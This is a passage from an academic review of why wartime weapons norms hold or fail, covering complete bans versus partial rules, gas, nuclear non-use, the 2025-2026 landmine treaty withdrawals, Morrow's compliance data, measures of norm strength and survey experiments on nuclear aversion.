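### Complete bans and partial rules

Scharre and Lamberth call clarity essential, citing Schelling's example of "no gas". They find that agreements banning a weapon altogether, such as gas or blinding lasers, have usually done better than rules that allow some uses and forbid others.

Their table supports this. It lists 17 bans on the use of a weapon for which the outcome is known. One of these, the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities from the air, belongs with the partial rules because it still allowed aircraft to bomb everything else. Of the other 16 bans, 13 were at least generally successful. Of the four partial rules (on bombing, submarines, incendiary weapons and, in 1980, landmines), three failed and one had mixed results.

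Scharre and Lamberth recognize exceptions. Many of the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow worked despite being extremely complicated. But they had only two parties, and they limited what each side built in peacetime rather than what it did in battle.

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are less simple than they look. Each opens with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, but the exceptions are in the definitions. The definition of a cluster munition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they also meet four technical conditions, and Australia made sure the wording exempted an artillery shell it owned. Crootof counts such narrow drafting as a strength. This is compatible with a preference for simple rules if the best rule picks out a small category and bans everything in it. But a narrow category can leave other ways to use the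 same weapon. The 1899 declaration covered gas in projectiles, so in the First World War Germany began by releasing it from canisters.

All this is hard to reconcile with Legro's reply to Schelling that belligerents usually understood the limits and broke them on purpose. If the German naval staff knew exactly what the submarine rules required, a clearer text would only have made the violations more obvious.

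Complete bans may instead work because they leave no small first step toward breaking them. A partial rule lets a navy build the weapon, train with it and take it to war, and from then on each further step is small. The German navy got rid of the submarine rules this way, one exception at a time. This explanation doesn't depend on enemies misunderstanding each other, so it fits Legro's evidence as well as Scharre and Lamberth's. Scharre and Lamberth themselves suggest that limits on submarines and aircraft might have lasted if states had banned both outright.

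### Is it clarity, or were the weapons not worth much?

States considered banning submarines outright in 1899 and again at the Washington conference of 1921–1922, but no such ban came into force because too many navies wanted submarines. The main difficulty with the finding on clarity is that governments accept complete bans on weapons they can do without and insist on partial rules for weapons they need. Complete bans would therefore have the better record even if wording made no difference.

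A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose states completely ban 90 of 100 weapons of low military value and 10 of 100 weapons of high value, and partially restrict the rest. Suppose also that restraint lasts for 90 percent of the low-value weapons and 20 percent of the high-value ones, however the rules are worded. Then 83 of the 100 complete bans succeed (81 plus 2), but only 27 of the 100 partial rules (9 plus 18). This gap is about as large as the one in the real table, even though clarity has no effect in the example.

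Separating the two explanations requires cases in which either the wording or the weapon's value changed while the other stayed the same. The surveys contain one case of each kind.

In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". They renewed the ban in 1907 in much the same words, but by then the airplane had been invented, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not join. The increased military value of attacking from the air seems to have kept them out. Crootof suggests that the broad phrase about new methods deterred states, but the 1899 version also contained that phrase.

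The history of landmines supports the opposite conclusion. In 1980 states adopted a protocol that regulated how armies could use them, which Scharre and Lamberth call unsuccessful. The 1997 treaty banned antipersonnel mines completely and did far better, though the weapon was much the same. This is probably the best evidence in any of the surveys that clarity helps, but the wording was not the only change. The Cold War had ended, a large campaign by private organizations had made mines notorious, and the new treaty also required members to destroy their stocks. Membership was also voluntary. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many of the states that did were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway.

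The two favorite examples of clear bans, those on blinding lasers and gas, don't settle the question either. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded one, and armies may still dazzle people temporarily or aim lasers at equipment. No state has broken the ban, but states have had little temptation to do so. Gas would be a better test, but experts disagree about its military value. According to Crootof, many people think the chemical ban succeeded because gas is of little military use to powerful states, but Crootof thinks it has proved useful in many situations. Scharre and Lamberth agree, pointing out that the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict vision, breathing and aim. If they are right, the ban restrained states from using a valuable weapon, but if ACOUP and other doubters are right, armies could easily do without gas.

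### Does it matter whether the rule is law?

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to arrangements that were never law. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs, though neither had signed an agreement against it.

Of the 34 binding rules with a known outcome, 22 (65 percent) were judged at least generally successful, as were four of the six informal arrangements (67 percent), leaving out the submarine ban that never came into force. However, this comparison overstates the success of informal restraint, because tacit understandings that fail tend to be left off lists, while failed treaties remain on record. For example, British and German restraint over bombing each other's cities is not listed separately.

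If legal status makes no difference, part of concordance is irrelevant, since Legro treats public ratification as a sign of commitment. Trabucco gives a reason for caution, citing the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as a case in which strong institutions and a taboo reinforced the law. The convention has inspectors and required its members to destroy their stocks, which an informal understanding could hardly have achieved. Law may therefore have a large effect on whether a government has a weapon, even if it does little to stop the government from using one that is ready.

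### Nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is arguably the most important case of restraint in modern history, but Scharre and Lamberth's table omits it, covering only nuclear tests, nuclear-free zones and the spread and number of weapons. The omission matters because non-use would be a striking exception in the table, since they regard military value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit and describe nuclear weapons as uniquely effective.

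The norm against using nuclear weapons is also hard to explain by concordance. No treaty that binds the nuclear powers forbids them to use the weapons, and several of them openly keep the option of using them first. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that use would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether use would always be illegal. On paper this norm is weaker than the submarine rules were in 1939. It is specific, because everyone understands "no nuclear weapons", and it is durable, having lasted 81 years.

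But durability can't explain how restraint in using nuclear weapons began. The United States didn't use them in the Korean War, which started only five years after it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

Nina Tannenwald attributes the long record of nuclear non-use to a taboo, a shared sense that using nuclear weapons is wrong as well as risky. Her argument starts from cases that deterrence explains badly, in which the United States held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam and the 1991 war with Iraq. She traces the taboo to antinuclear movements, diplomacy at the United Nations and officials who came to feel that a nuclear attack would put their country outside civilized society. Some leaders resented the taboo, which is evidence that they felt constrained by it.

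There are other explanations for why nuclear weapons were not used in each of these wars. In Korea, American planners had a limited stock and worried about a wider war with the Soviet Union. Jungle trails in Vietnam made poor targets, and conventional bombing was enough in Iraq. Nuclear weapons may be extremely valuable for deterring an attack but of little use in most battles, in which case "military value" is too crude a category. Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine and in 2024 widened the stated conditions for nuclear use, but it has not used them. It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the taboo and how much to fear of what other countries would do. The archives left the same question open about gas in the 1940s.

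### Gas after 1945

Iraq broke the gas ban in the 1980s, when the ban should have been stronger than in 1939. It was as clear as ever, it had survived a world war, and many more states had joined it, including the United States. From 1983 Iraqi forces used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 they gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984. The Security Council condemned it but imposed no penalty, and several powerful states went on supporting Iraq.

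Iraq faced larger armies and found gas effective against them, and Iran could not retaliate with gas on any significant scale. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, rather than the world's disapproval, restrains armies in wartime, and this case fits their view well.

The 1993 convention came too late to protect the Iranians, but in negotiating it states upheld the norm and closed the gap that had allowed them to keep gas for retaliation. Nearly every country has joined, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Legro's idea of durability allows for this, since a norm can become stronger when others defend it after a violation.

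Syria, under the government that fell in December 2024, is a similar case. In August 2013 government forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered more than a thousand tons of chemicals, but international inspectors found that it later kept using chlorine and sarin. The government used these weapons against rebel areas that could not retaliate.

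In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of violating the chemical weapons ban in Ukraine by using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and by using riot-control gas to drive soldiers out of trenches. Inspectors have since found riot-control gas in samples from the front but have not said who used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russian use was widespread and growing. Russia denies the accusations.

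The rule against chemical weapons is mostly clear, but less so for riot-control gas. The convention lets police use it on crowds but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, a distinction that Scharre and Lamberth call perverse. If the accusations are right, Russia has mostly used riot-control gas instead of nerve agents, which would be more lethal and much harder to deny. A clear rule may affect how a government violates it, even if it doesn't prevent the violation.

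### The landmine withdrawals

In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine treaty generally successful but noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving it as early as 2014. They warned that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, other countries might ask whether goodwill was worth the loss of a useful weapon for defending a border.

Five countries have left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. In March 2025, the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their troops needed more freedom in choosing weapons.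 Finland's government cited Russia as a long-term danger. All five countries promised to keep protecting civilians.

Ukraine says it has suspended the Ottawa Treaty for the duration of the war. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada, the UN and legal experts respond that the treaty does not permit this. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia, which never joined, has used mines on a huge scale and gained "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This argument relies on reciprocity, but the treaty's members promised to give up mines whether or not their opponents did.

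By Legro's criteria, the norm had barely weakened when the five states decided to leave. The treaty's text was unchanged, it had been in force for 26 years, and it still has 162 members, about 3 percent fewer than before the five left. But the losses were concentrated where the temptation was greatest. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and five of them have left the treaty. The exception is Norway, which hosted the final negotiations in 1997. It may have stayed in because it is attached to the treaty, or because its border is short and far to the north.

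The number of members is therefore a poor guide to what states will do when the threat changes. Most of the 162 have no hostile army nearby, so their staying in the treaty is little evidence of what they would do if they had one. Other states have defended the rule only with words, and the five have faced no serious penalty. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief asked governments in June 2026 to recommit to ending the use of mines.

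Under the treaty, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years even the large powers outside it mostly avoided using them, by Global Rift's account. The recent trend is worse. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

The way the five states left also suggests that they gave the landmine rule some weight. They announced their intentions, took the decision through their parliaments and gave the required notice. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stayed in the biological weapons treaty and broke it in secret. A government that cared nothing for the landmine rule could have tried the same, although keeping minefields along the Russian border secret would defeat much of their purpose, which is to deter.

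## Statistics and measurement: many wars, and newer ways to gauge a norm's strength

Scharre and Lamberth gave each weapons ban a single grade, although a rule can hold in one war and fail in the next. Statistical studies instead measure how each state treated each of its enemies in each war, including obscure wars that nobody would pick as an example, and whether states that had ratified a treaty behaved better than states that had not.

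### Coding a century of wars

The political scientist James Morrow has done the most detailed work of this kind. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the data, and *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) gives the first results. Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* (2014) develops these results, and a draft of it, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), sets out the numbers at length.

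The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. One case is one state's conduct toward one enemy on one subject, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. The nine subjects are gas and germ weapons, ceasefires, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners, civilians and declarations of war. For each case, researchers used histories and press reports to rate how serious the violations were and how often they happened. Morrow combined the two ratings into four levels of compliance. Excluding declarations of war, 947 cases had usable evidence. Of these, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high and 21 percent low. In the other 6 percent, the state largely ignored the rule.

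Two of Morrow's variables roughly match Legro's criteria: ratification matches concordance, and clarity matches specificity. Nothing in the data matches durability. For ratification, a state counts as bound if it had ratified the most recent treaty in force when the war began, so Japan, which had signed but not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, counts as unbound in the Second World War. Clarity rates how plainly a state's conduct broke the law.

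### Which rules armies kept

The draft's tables also score pairs of enemies by adding the two sides' levels. A pair scores 2 if both sides complied fully and 8 if both ignored the rule.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | Neither side broke the rules | Average score | Average where both sides broke them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | 102 | 77% | 2.49 | 5.89 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 38% | 3.29 | 4.53 |
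| Aerial bombing | 80 | 25% | 3.39 | 4.70 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 24% | 3.56 | 5.13 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 3% | 4.18 | 4.38 |
| The wounded | 59 | 3% | 4.24 | 4.74 |
| Prisoners | 85 | 7% | 4.64 | 5.34 |
| Civilians | 90 | 2% | 5.09 | 5.39 |

The ban on gas has the best compliance record and the rules on treating civilians the worst. Morrow attributes this ranking to who can commit a violation. A soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individual soldiers commit violations, the enemy can't easily tell whether the violations were policy, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. In the repeated game, this means the chance of a mistake is high even when the rule is well drafted.

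The ranking gives the robustness hypothesis little help. The simple ban on gas is at the top, as specificity would predict. But the rules on prisoners and the wounded were old, detailed and widely ratified, and they did worse than the limits on bombing, for which no treaty was ever in force. (Morrow judged bombing by draft treaties.)

The compliance record for gas is also inflated, because Morrow assumed that any state could have made chemical weapons. A small army without a chemical industry therefore counts as complying when it fought without them. Where both sides used gas, the average score is the worst in the table. That average is based on only nine pairs, but one might expect it from Schelling's argument about "no gas", since there is no obvious place to stop once that line is crossed.

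### Did ratification help?

At first sight, ratifying the relevant treaty seemed to make almost no difference to compliance. States that had ratified complied fully in 41 percent of cases, and states that had not did so in 40 percent. On a scale where higher scores mean worse compliance, pairs in which both sides had ratified averaged 3.78, and pairs in which neither had averaged 3.74. Pairs in which only one side had ratified did worst, averaging 4.23.

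But these averages combine very different subjects. Morrow separates the subjects where officers control most violations (the first four in the table) from those where any soldier can commit one.

| | Neither side ratified | Both sides ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Officers control most violations | 3.21 (119 pairs) | 2.84 (104 pairs) |
| Any soldier can commit them | 5.09 (47 pairs) | 4.40 (157 pairs) |
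| All subjects | 3.74 (166 pairs) | 3.78 (261 pairs) |

Pairs in which both states had ratified did better within each group. The advantage disappears in the total only because more of these pairs fall under the subjects with bad records.

The gap in the first row comes entirely from the difference between bombing and other subjects. No state ever ratified a treaty on bombing, so all 80 bombing pairs are among the 119 in which neither side had ratified. The remaining 39 pairs average 2.84, the same as the pairs in which both sides had ratified. The gap in the second row doesn't have this problem, though differences between other subjects, such as prisoners and civilians, could explain some of it.

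Morrow's main estimates control for each subject separately, and for the balance of power, the intensity of the war and whether a state was a democracy. They still show a benefit when both sides had ratified, mostly through reciprocity. Each side's conduct generally tracked the other's, and joint ratification roughly doubled the strength of this link. A stronger link gives each side more reason to comply, but also means that violations bring more violations in return. The net gain in full compliance was noticeable but not large.

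Democracies that had ratified complied more than those that had not, even when the enemy was not bound. For other states, ratifying alone made no real difference. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, and their bombing campaigns account for about a third of that effect.

Concordance therefore seems to matter mainly between the two enemies, which is close to Schelling's view of the Geneva rules. These results provide little evidence on whether signatures from many other states add anything.

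### What the data can say about clarity and age

Morrow's clarity variable can't test the main part of Legro's claim because it covers only violations. A rule so clear that everyone obeyed it would have no clarity rating.

The variable can test whether states respond more strongly to plain violations than to debatable ones, but the draft reports the result inconsistently. Morrow says in one place that clarity had little real effect on the response, and in another that states responded more strongly to clear violations. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), the technical chapters written for specialists, suggests why. Clarity strengthened the response only between enemies that had not both ratified. Where both had ratified, only ten cases involved violations in open legal dispute, too few to compare with the rest.

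The draft's figures on definite violations may be more informative. Where both sides had ratified and somebody broke the rules, 84 percent of the pairs included a definite violation, compared with about half where neither had ratified. Treaties probably do make the law clearer, but armies that had accepted them still clearly violated them. This fits Legro's observation that belligerents usually knew where the limits were. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, accepts that unclear rules can cause cooperation to break down, but points out that states have trouble making rules precise in advance.

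The closest thing to evidence on durability is the timing of violations within a war. By Morrow's estimates, a state had about a 15 percent chance of breaking a given rule first within a month, more than 30 percent within six months and more than half within two years. The daily risk was highest at the start and fell to about an eighth of that level after a year. Once one side broke a rule, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of breaking it too within five days, though the data can't show that this was retaliation.

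The average risk of failure can fall as a group of rules ages even if no rule gets stronger, because weak rules tend to fail sooner. Suppose half of all rules have a 20 percent chance of failing each month and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average risk in the first month is 10.5 percent. After a year most of the weak rules have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is 2.4 percent, although the risk for each surviving rule has not changed. Long-lasting norms may be strong for the same reason, in which case their age would indicate their strength without having caused it.

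Morrow attributes the early violations to strategic advantage, since a state that gains from breaking a rule has no reason to wait. Of 17 serious early violations that the statistical model did not predict, Morrow judged that 11, including the German submarine campaign of 1939, favored the violator even if the victim retaliated. Like other strategic explanations, these judgments benefit from hindsight.

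### Civilians

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied the killing of civilians, the subject with the worst record. They estimated how many enemy civilians each state intentionally killed in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003, and found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. The same was true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides were parties to the treaty. Excluding the two world wars did not change the result.

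The course and purpose of the war mattered much more. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and campaigns against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that states target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production, which is a version of the strategic advantage explanation.

In both studies, a state's own ratification does little by itself, at least outside democracies. Joint ratification helps in Morrow's data but makes no difference in Valentino and colleagues' data. Part of the reason may be that Morrow's estimate averages over eight subjects, and reciprocity should work worst for civilians, who usually can't hit back. The measures also differ. A government that kills ten thousand people instead of a hundred thousand may stay at Morrow's lowest level of compliance, but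 Valentino and colleagues would record a large improvement.

Outside states might enforce the rule when the victims can't. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article on the same problem, argues that belligerents will spare civilians if they think third parties are likely enough to coerce them. If so, the number of states that accept the rule matters less than whether any of them would enforce it.

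Both data sets leave out civil wars. According to the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, newer research also covers rebel groups and suggests that some follow the law to win international support.

### The selection problem

The biggest difficulty in all these studies is that states choose which treaties to ratify. A government that already intends to treat prisoners well gives up little by promising to do so. If such governments ratify and others stay out, members will behave better than non-members even if the treaty doesn't change any state's behavior.

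Morrow's own theory allows for this. In it, ratification signals intent, and states planning violations may decline to ratify to avoid raising false expectations. The signal can still be useful, because each side learns from it what to expect from the other. But that is no reason to think a reluctant government would behave better if diplomats talked it into ratifying.

The results for democracies, for example, have two possible explanations. Ratification may constrain democracies because voters and courts hold leaders to it, or democracies may read treaties carefully and ratify only what they are willing to obey, while dictatorships sign with less thought. Either would lead democracies to comply more with the treaties they have ratified. Reservations also look like signals. Nondemocracies that attached a reservation to a treaty committed somewhat more violations, as Legro's reading of reservations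 would suggest, but democracies that attached one did not.

Political scientists had already debated this in research on monetary agreements. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that much of the apparent effect of joining an agreement came from differences between the states that joined and those that did not. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared states that had been similar beforehand. That method is harder to apply to war, because there are far fewer wars than years of monetary policy, and the states that fight them are seldom alike.

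The most helpful comparison in Morrow's data is between ratifiers whose enemy had also ratified and ratifiers whose enemy had not. A state chooses whether to ratify but can't choose for its enemy, so its own good intentions can't easily explain a difference between the two groups. Nondemocracies that had ratified behaved better toward enemies that had ratified too, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. The evidence for democracies is weaker.

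But enemies that ratify differ in other ways from enemies that don't. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, begins with Germany in the Second World War. Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but it treated prisoners very differently on its western and eastern fronts. Britain and the United States had ratified the 1929 convention and the Soviet Union had not, so the case fits Morrow's theory. More than half of Germany's Soviet prisoners died. But Germany was fighting a war of extermination in the east, and it's hard to believe that Soviet ratification would have saved many of them.

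Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. *Regulating Conflict*, a study of which states joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their later protocols, traces the decision partly to formative events in their history. If states with violent pasts or dangerous neighbors are quicker to join, members may be more tempted to break the rules than non-members, and a treaty that restrained them could still appear to have no effect. So the null result of Valentino and colleagues does not prove that the conventions saved no lives.

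Ratification of the Geneva Conventions is also no longer a useful measure. Every state has now joined them, so membership can't explain why some belligerents comply and others don't.

### Measures since 1997

Newer measures go beyond the list of ratifications. In *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021), Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon complain that scholars call norms strong or weak without an agreed measure, which makes competing claims hard to test. They define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations about a principled idea, and assess it by concordance and by institutionalization, meaning how far international institutions have adopted the idea. By this measure, the expectation that courts should punish atrocities became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while the expectation that societies should establish the truth about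 them came later and is still weak. Their measure keeps concordance from Legro's scheme but drops specificity and durability as separate criteria.

In *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, Stimmer (2025) again treats clarity as central to a norm's strength. Stimmer considers a norm stronger when expectations about how to apply it are clearer, and when those expectations cover more situations or more of the important actors share them. Stimmer separates the rule that a government invokes from the action that it says the rule permits or requires. In the 1939 dispute over armed merchant ships, Germany and Britain agreed on the rule but not on the action. Both appealed to the submarine rules, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether a captain could sink a merchant ship that carried a gun. Stimmer calls this outcome "norm recognition" and considers it fairly stable because the parties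 still share the rule.

In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo (2019) look at who supports a norm, including courts, rebel groups and the public as well as governments. They compare these supporters to an investor's portfolio. Varied support is safer because a single shock can make similar supporters abandon the norm together. The landmine treaty fits this idea, since it lost members along Russia's border but survived because most of its other members were far away.

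Other scholars study how norms decline. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, which are more damaging. Zimmermann and colleagues asked what turns the first kind into the second. In their four modern cases (torture, commercial whaling, the responsibility to protect and the International Criminal Court), the shift came when challengers thought the institutions were treating them unfairly. In their two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

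Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn asked in 2012 why norms sometimes disappear. As Simmons and Jo summarize their answer, a norm erodes when states openly break it and go unpunished, until breaking it becomes normal. Precision could either slow or speed this erosion. Violations of a precise rule are easier to see and so easier to punish, but it is also easier to see when they go unpunished, so a precise norm might then collapse faster than a vague one. Legro's scheme counts specificity only as a source of strength.

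Scholars still have no standard measure of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, the 2025 review by Lesch and Zimmermann, finds that they look at a norm's legal character and institutionalization, how far states comply with and implement it, and its concordance, often in combination. Clarity is at most a part of legal character and institutionalization.

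### The submarine rules under three schemes

In this rough scoring, the strength of the submarine rules depends heavily on which measure is used. The first row gives Legro's ratings for August 1939, and the other rows apply the newer indicators to the same historical record.

| Scheme | August 1939 | End of 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Legro | Specificity medium, durability high, concordance very high | Durability lower, the rest much the same |
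| Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | Concordance very high, institutionalization medium | Much the same |
| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Concordance very high, outside reactions strong, compliance good except for Italy, implementation good on paper | Compliance and implementation collapsed, outside reactions weak |

Institutionalization is only medium. The 1936 protocol was binding and had no end date, but it had no organization, inspectors or court to monitor or enforce it, and the naval patrols that states agreed on at Nyon were temporary.

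Under all three schemes, the rules would have rated as fairly strong on the eve of the war, but they lasted only about six weeks. The two-part scheme would also have predicted the eight wartime choices no better than Legro did. It still ranks submarines above gas and gas above bombing, so it scores the same 3.5 out of 8.

The distinction between disputing a norm's application and disputing its validity also fails to predict restraint. In the autumn of 1939 Germany was disputing how the rules applied to armed and darkened ships, and did not openly deny that merchant ships deserved protection. The reasoning of Zimmermann and colleagues implies that the norm should have stayed robust. In one sense it did, since the judges at Nuremberg still held Dönitz to the rules in 1946, but it had not protected the crews of the ships his submarines sank. A norm can survive as a standard for judging conduct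 after it has stopped restraining anyone, so research on whether norms survive may reveal little about restraint.

### Measures that include compliance

Only the third of the three schemes clearly shows the collapse, and it does so by counting violations, so using it to predict restraint would be circular. The same warning applies to Simmons and Jo, who include the actions of states and other actors in their assessment, and to Panke and Petersohn, whose account of erosion is about non-compliance. Institutionalization and concordance don't require a count of violations, and neither does Stimmer's measure, which relies on what governments say.

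The error can be large. Suppose an index adds up, with equal weight, compliance and three indicators unrelated to it. The index will still have a correlation of 0.5 with compliance (one divided by the square root of four), which would pass for a strong result in political science. If a second indicator, such as implementation, moves exactly with compliance, the correlation rises to about 0.8. A researcher could then report that strong norms produce restraint when the data contained no such effect.

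## Experiments: how citizens and AI models treat norms in simulated choices

Because states choose which treaties to ratify, Morrow could not fully separate a treaty's effect from that of the kind of government that joins it. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning who hears about a rule, or how much someone would gain by breaking it. But they can only run these experiments on people who aren't fighting a war or, more recently, on AI models in simulated wars.

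### Precise rules and public opinion

The experiment closest to Legro's first criterion, specificity, is in Wallace (2013), *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, which used two national surveys of Americans and varied what respondents read about legal commitments. Reading about a commitment reduced support for torture, most of all where the pressure to use it was greatest. Wallace also varied the agreement's design along the three dimensions proposed by Abbott and colleagues. Precision and third-party enforcement mattered more than whether the agreement was legally binding, which made little difference.

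So precision did change opinion, which gives the specificity criterion some support. But Wallace was less certain about the effects of design than about the effect of law in general, and both varied with respondents' political ideology. Survey answers are also limited evidence of what happens in interrogations. The United States had ratified a convention that defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering. In 2002 lawyers at the Justice Department advised that physical pain was severe only if it resembled the pain of organ failure or death. Interrogators worked from the government's reading of the rule, which the public did not see until 2004.

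Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether the public pushes a democracy to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. This only partly fits Morrow's records, in which democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better even when the enemy was not bound by it. Public opinion may not explain their conduct in those cases.

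### An old norm against a military gain

The norm against using nuclear weapons is clear and more than eighty years old, so by two of Legro's criteria it should hold up well when breaking it would be advantageous. Tannenwald calls it a "taboo", which implies something stronger than a rule that people usually follow. As Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains, changing the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a taboo should not easily change people's belief that breaking it is wrong.

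Press, Sagan and Valentino (*Atomic Aversion*, 2013) tested the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons. Respondents read a mock news story about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. When the conventional strike was just as likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about half did. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness.

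That conclusion gives too little weight to the condition with equal chances. If people didn't care which kind of weapon their country used, they would have split about evenly, but they chose the conventional missiles by roughly four to one. The norm strongly influenced their choice when the chances were equal, though about three in ten respondents weren't willing to halve the chance of success to follow it.

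Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked respondents about an invented war with Iran that resembled the American situation in 1945. The United States could either continue a ground assault, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to a summary of a talk about the study, published under the same title by CISAC, Stanford's center for international security, 60 percent of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to avoid the ground assault. The same share approved of one that would kill 2 million, and 67 percent approved of a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

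The 7-point gap between the two attacks that would kill 100,000 people is a rough estimate of how much the nuclear norm mattered in this scenario. It is rough because the summary reports approval for the nuclear attacks but preference for the conventional one. The conventional attack also broke an old and widely accepted norm, the one against deliberately killing civilians. Sagan and Valentino called public support for that norm shallow.

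These results count against the idea that a durable norm is unbreakable, but they are a weaker test of Legro's hypothesis. Both experiments kept the norm the same and varied the gain from breaking it, so they mostly tested the effect of strategic advantage. A test of durability would keep that gain the same and vary the norm's age, for example by telling some respondents that a ban had lasted eighty years and others that states had agreed on it last spring.

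### The Iran scenario in 2024

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the Iran scenario in September and October 2024 with 2,957 American adults. They split the respondents among fourteen surveys that differed in how many American soldiers the ground war would kill and how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill. In every version the United States would win the war anyway.

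| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support for the bomb rose with the number of soldiers at risk. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than a fifth of respondents preferred the bomb. Slovic and colleagues had argued beforehand that such a rise would be evidence against a taboo, and it shows that many people weigh the norm against other things. But no more than half of respondents chose the bomb in any of the fourteen surveys, and nearly two-thirds refused to kill 2 million people to save 40,000 soldiers.

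These levels are lower than the 60 percent in the earlier study. Each survey had about 200 respondents, so a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, too little to explain the difference. The wording of the question may explain part of it, because Slovic and colleagues asked which option people preferred, and it is easier to approve of a strike than to choose one. Their respondents came from a paid online panel, were mostly well educated and included nearly as many Republicans as Democrats, so the two studies don't show that the norm grew stronger between 2017 and 2024.

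People facing the same norm also differed a great deal. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each respondent held, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as those who held one or none. Punitive attitudes accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000, but among highly punitive respondents the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 percent. Because these people all faced the same norm, its robustness can't explain the differences between them, just as it couldn't explain those between Britain and Germany.

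Later in the survey, respondents could choose between the ground war and both bombs. Among those who had first seen only the larger bomb, adding the smaller one increased total support for a nuclear strike. This is a problem for Schelling's line of "no nuclear weapons", because people offered a choice of strikes may ask how many deaths are acceptable instead of whether to use the weapon at all. But a simpler explanation is that some people had rejected the larger bomb only because 2 million deaths were too many. Among those who had first seen the smaller bomb, adding the larger one barely changed total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

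### Foreign publics and people in office

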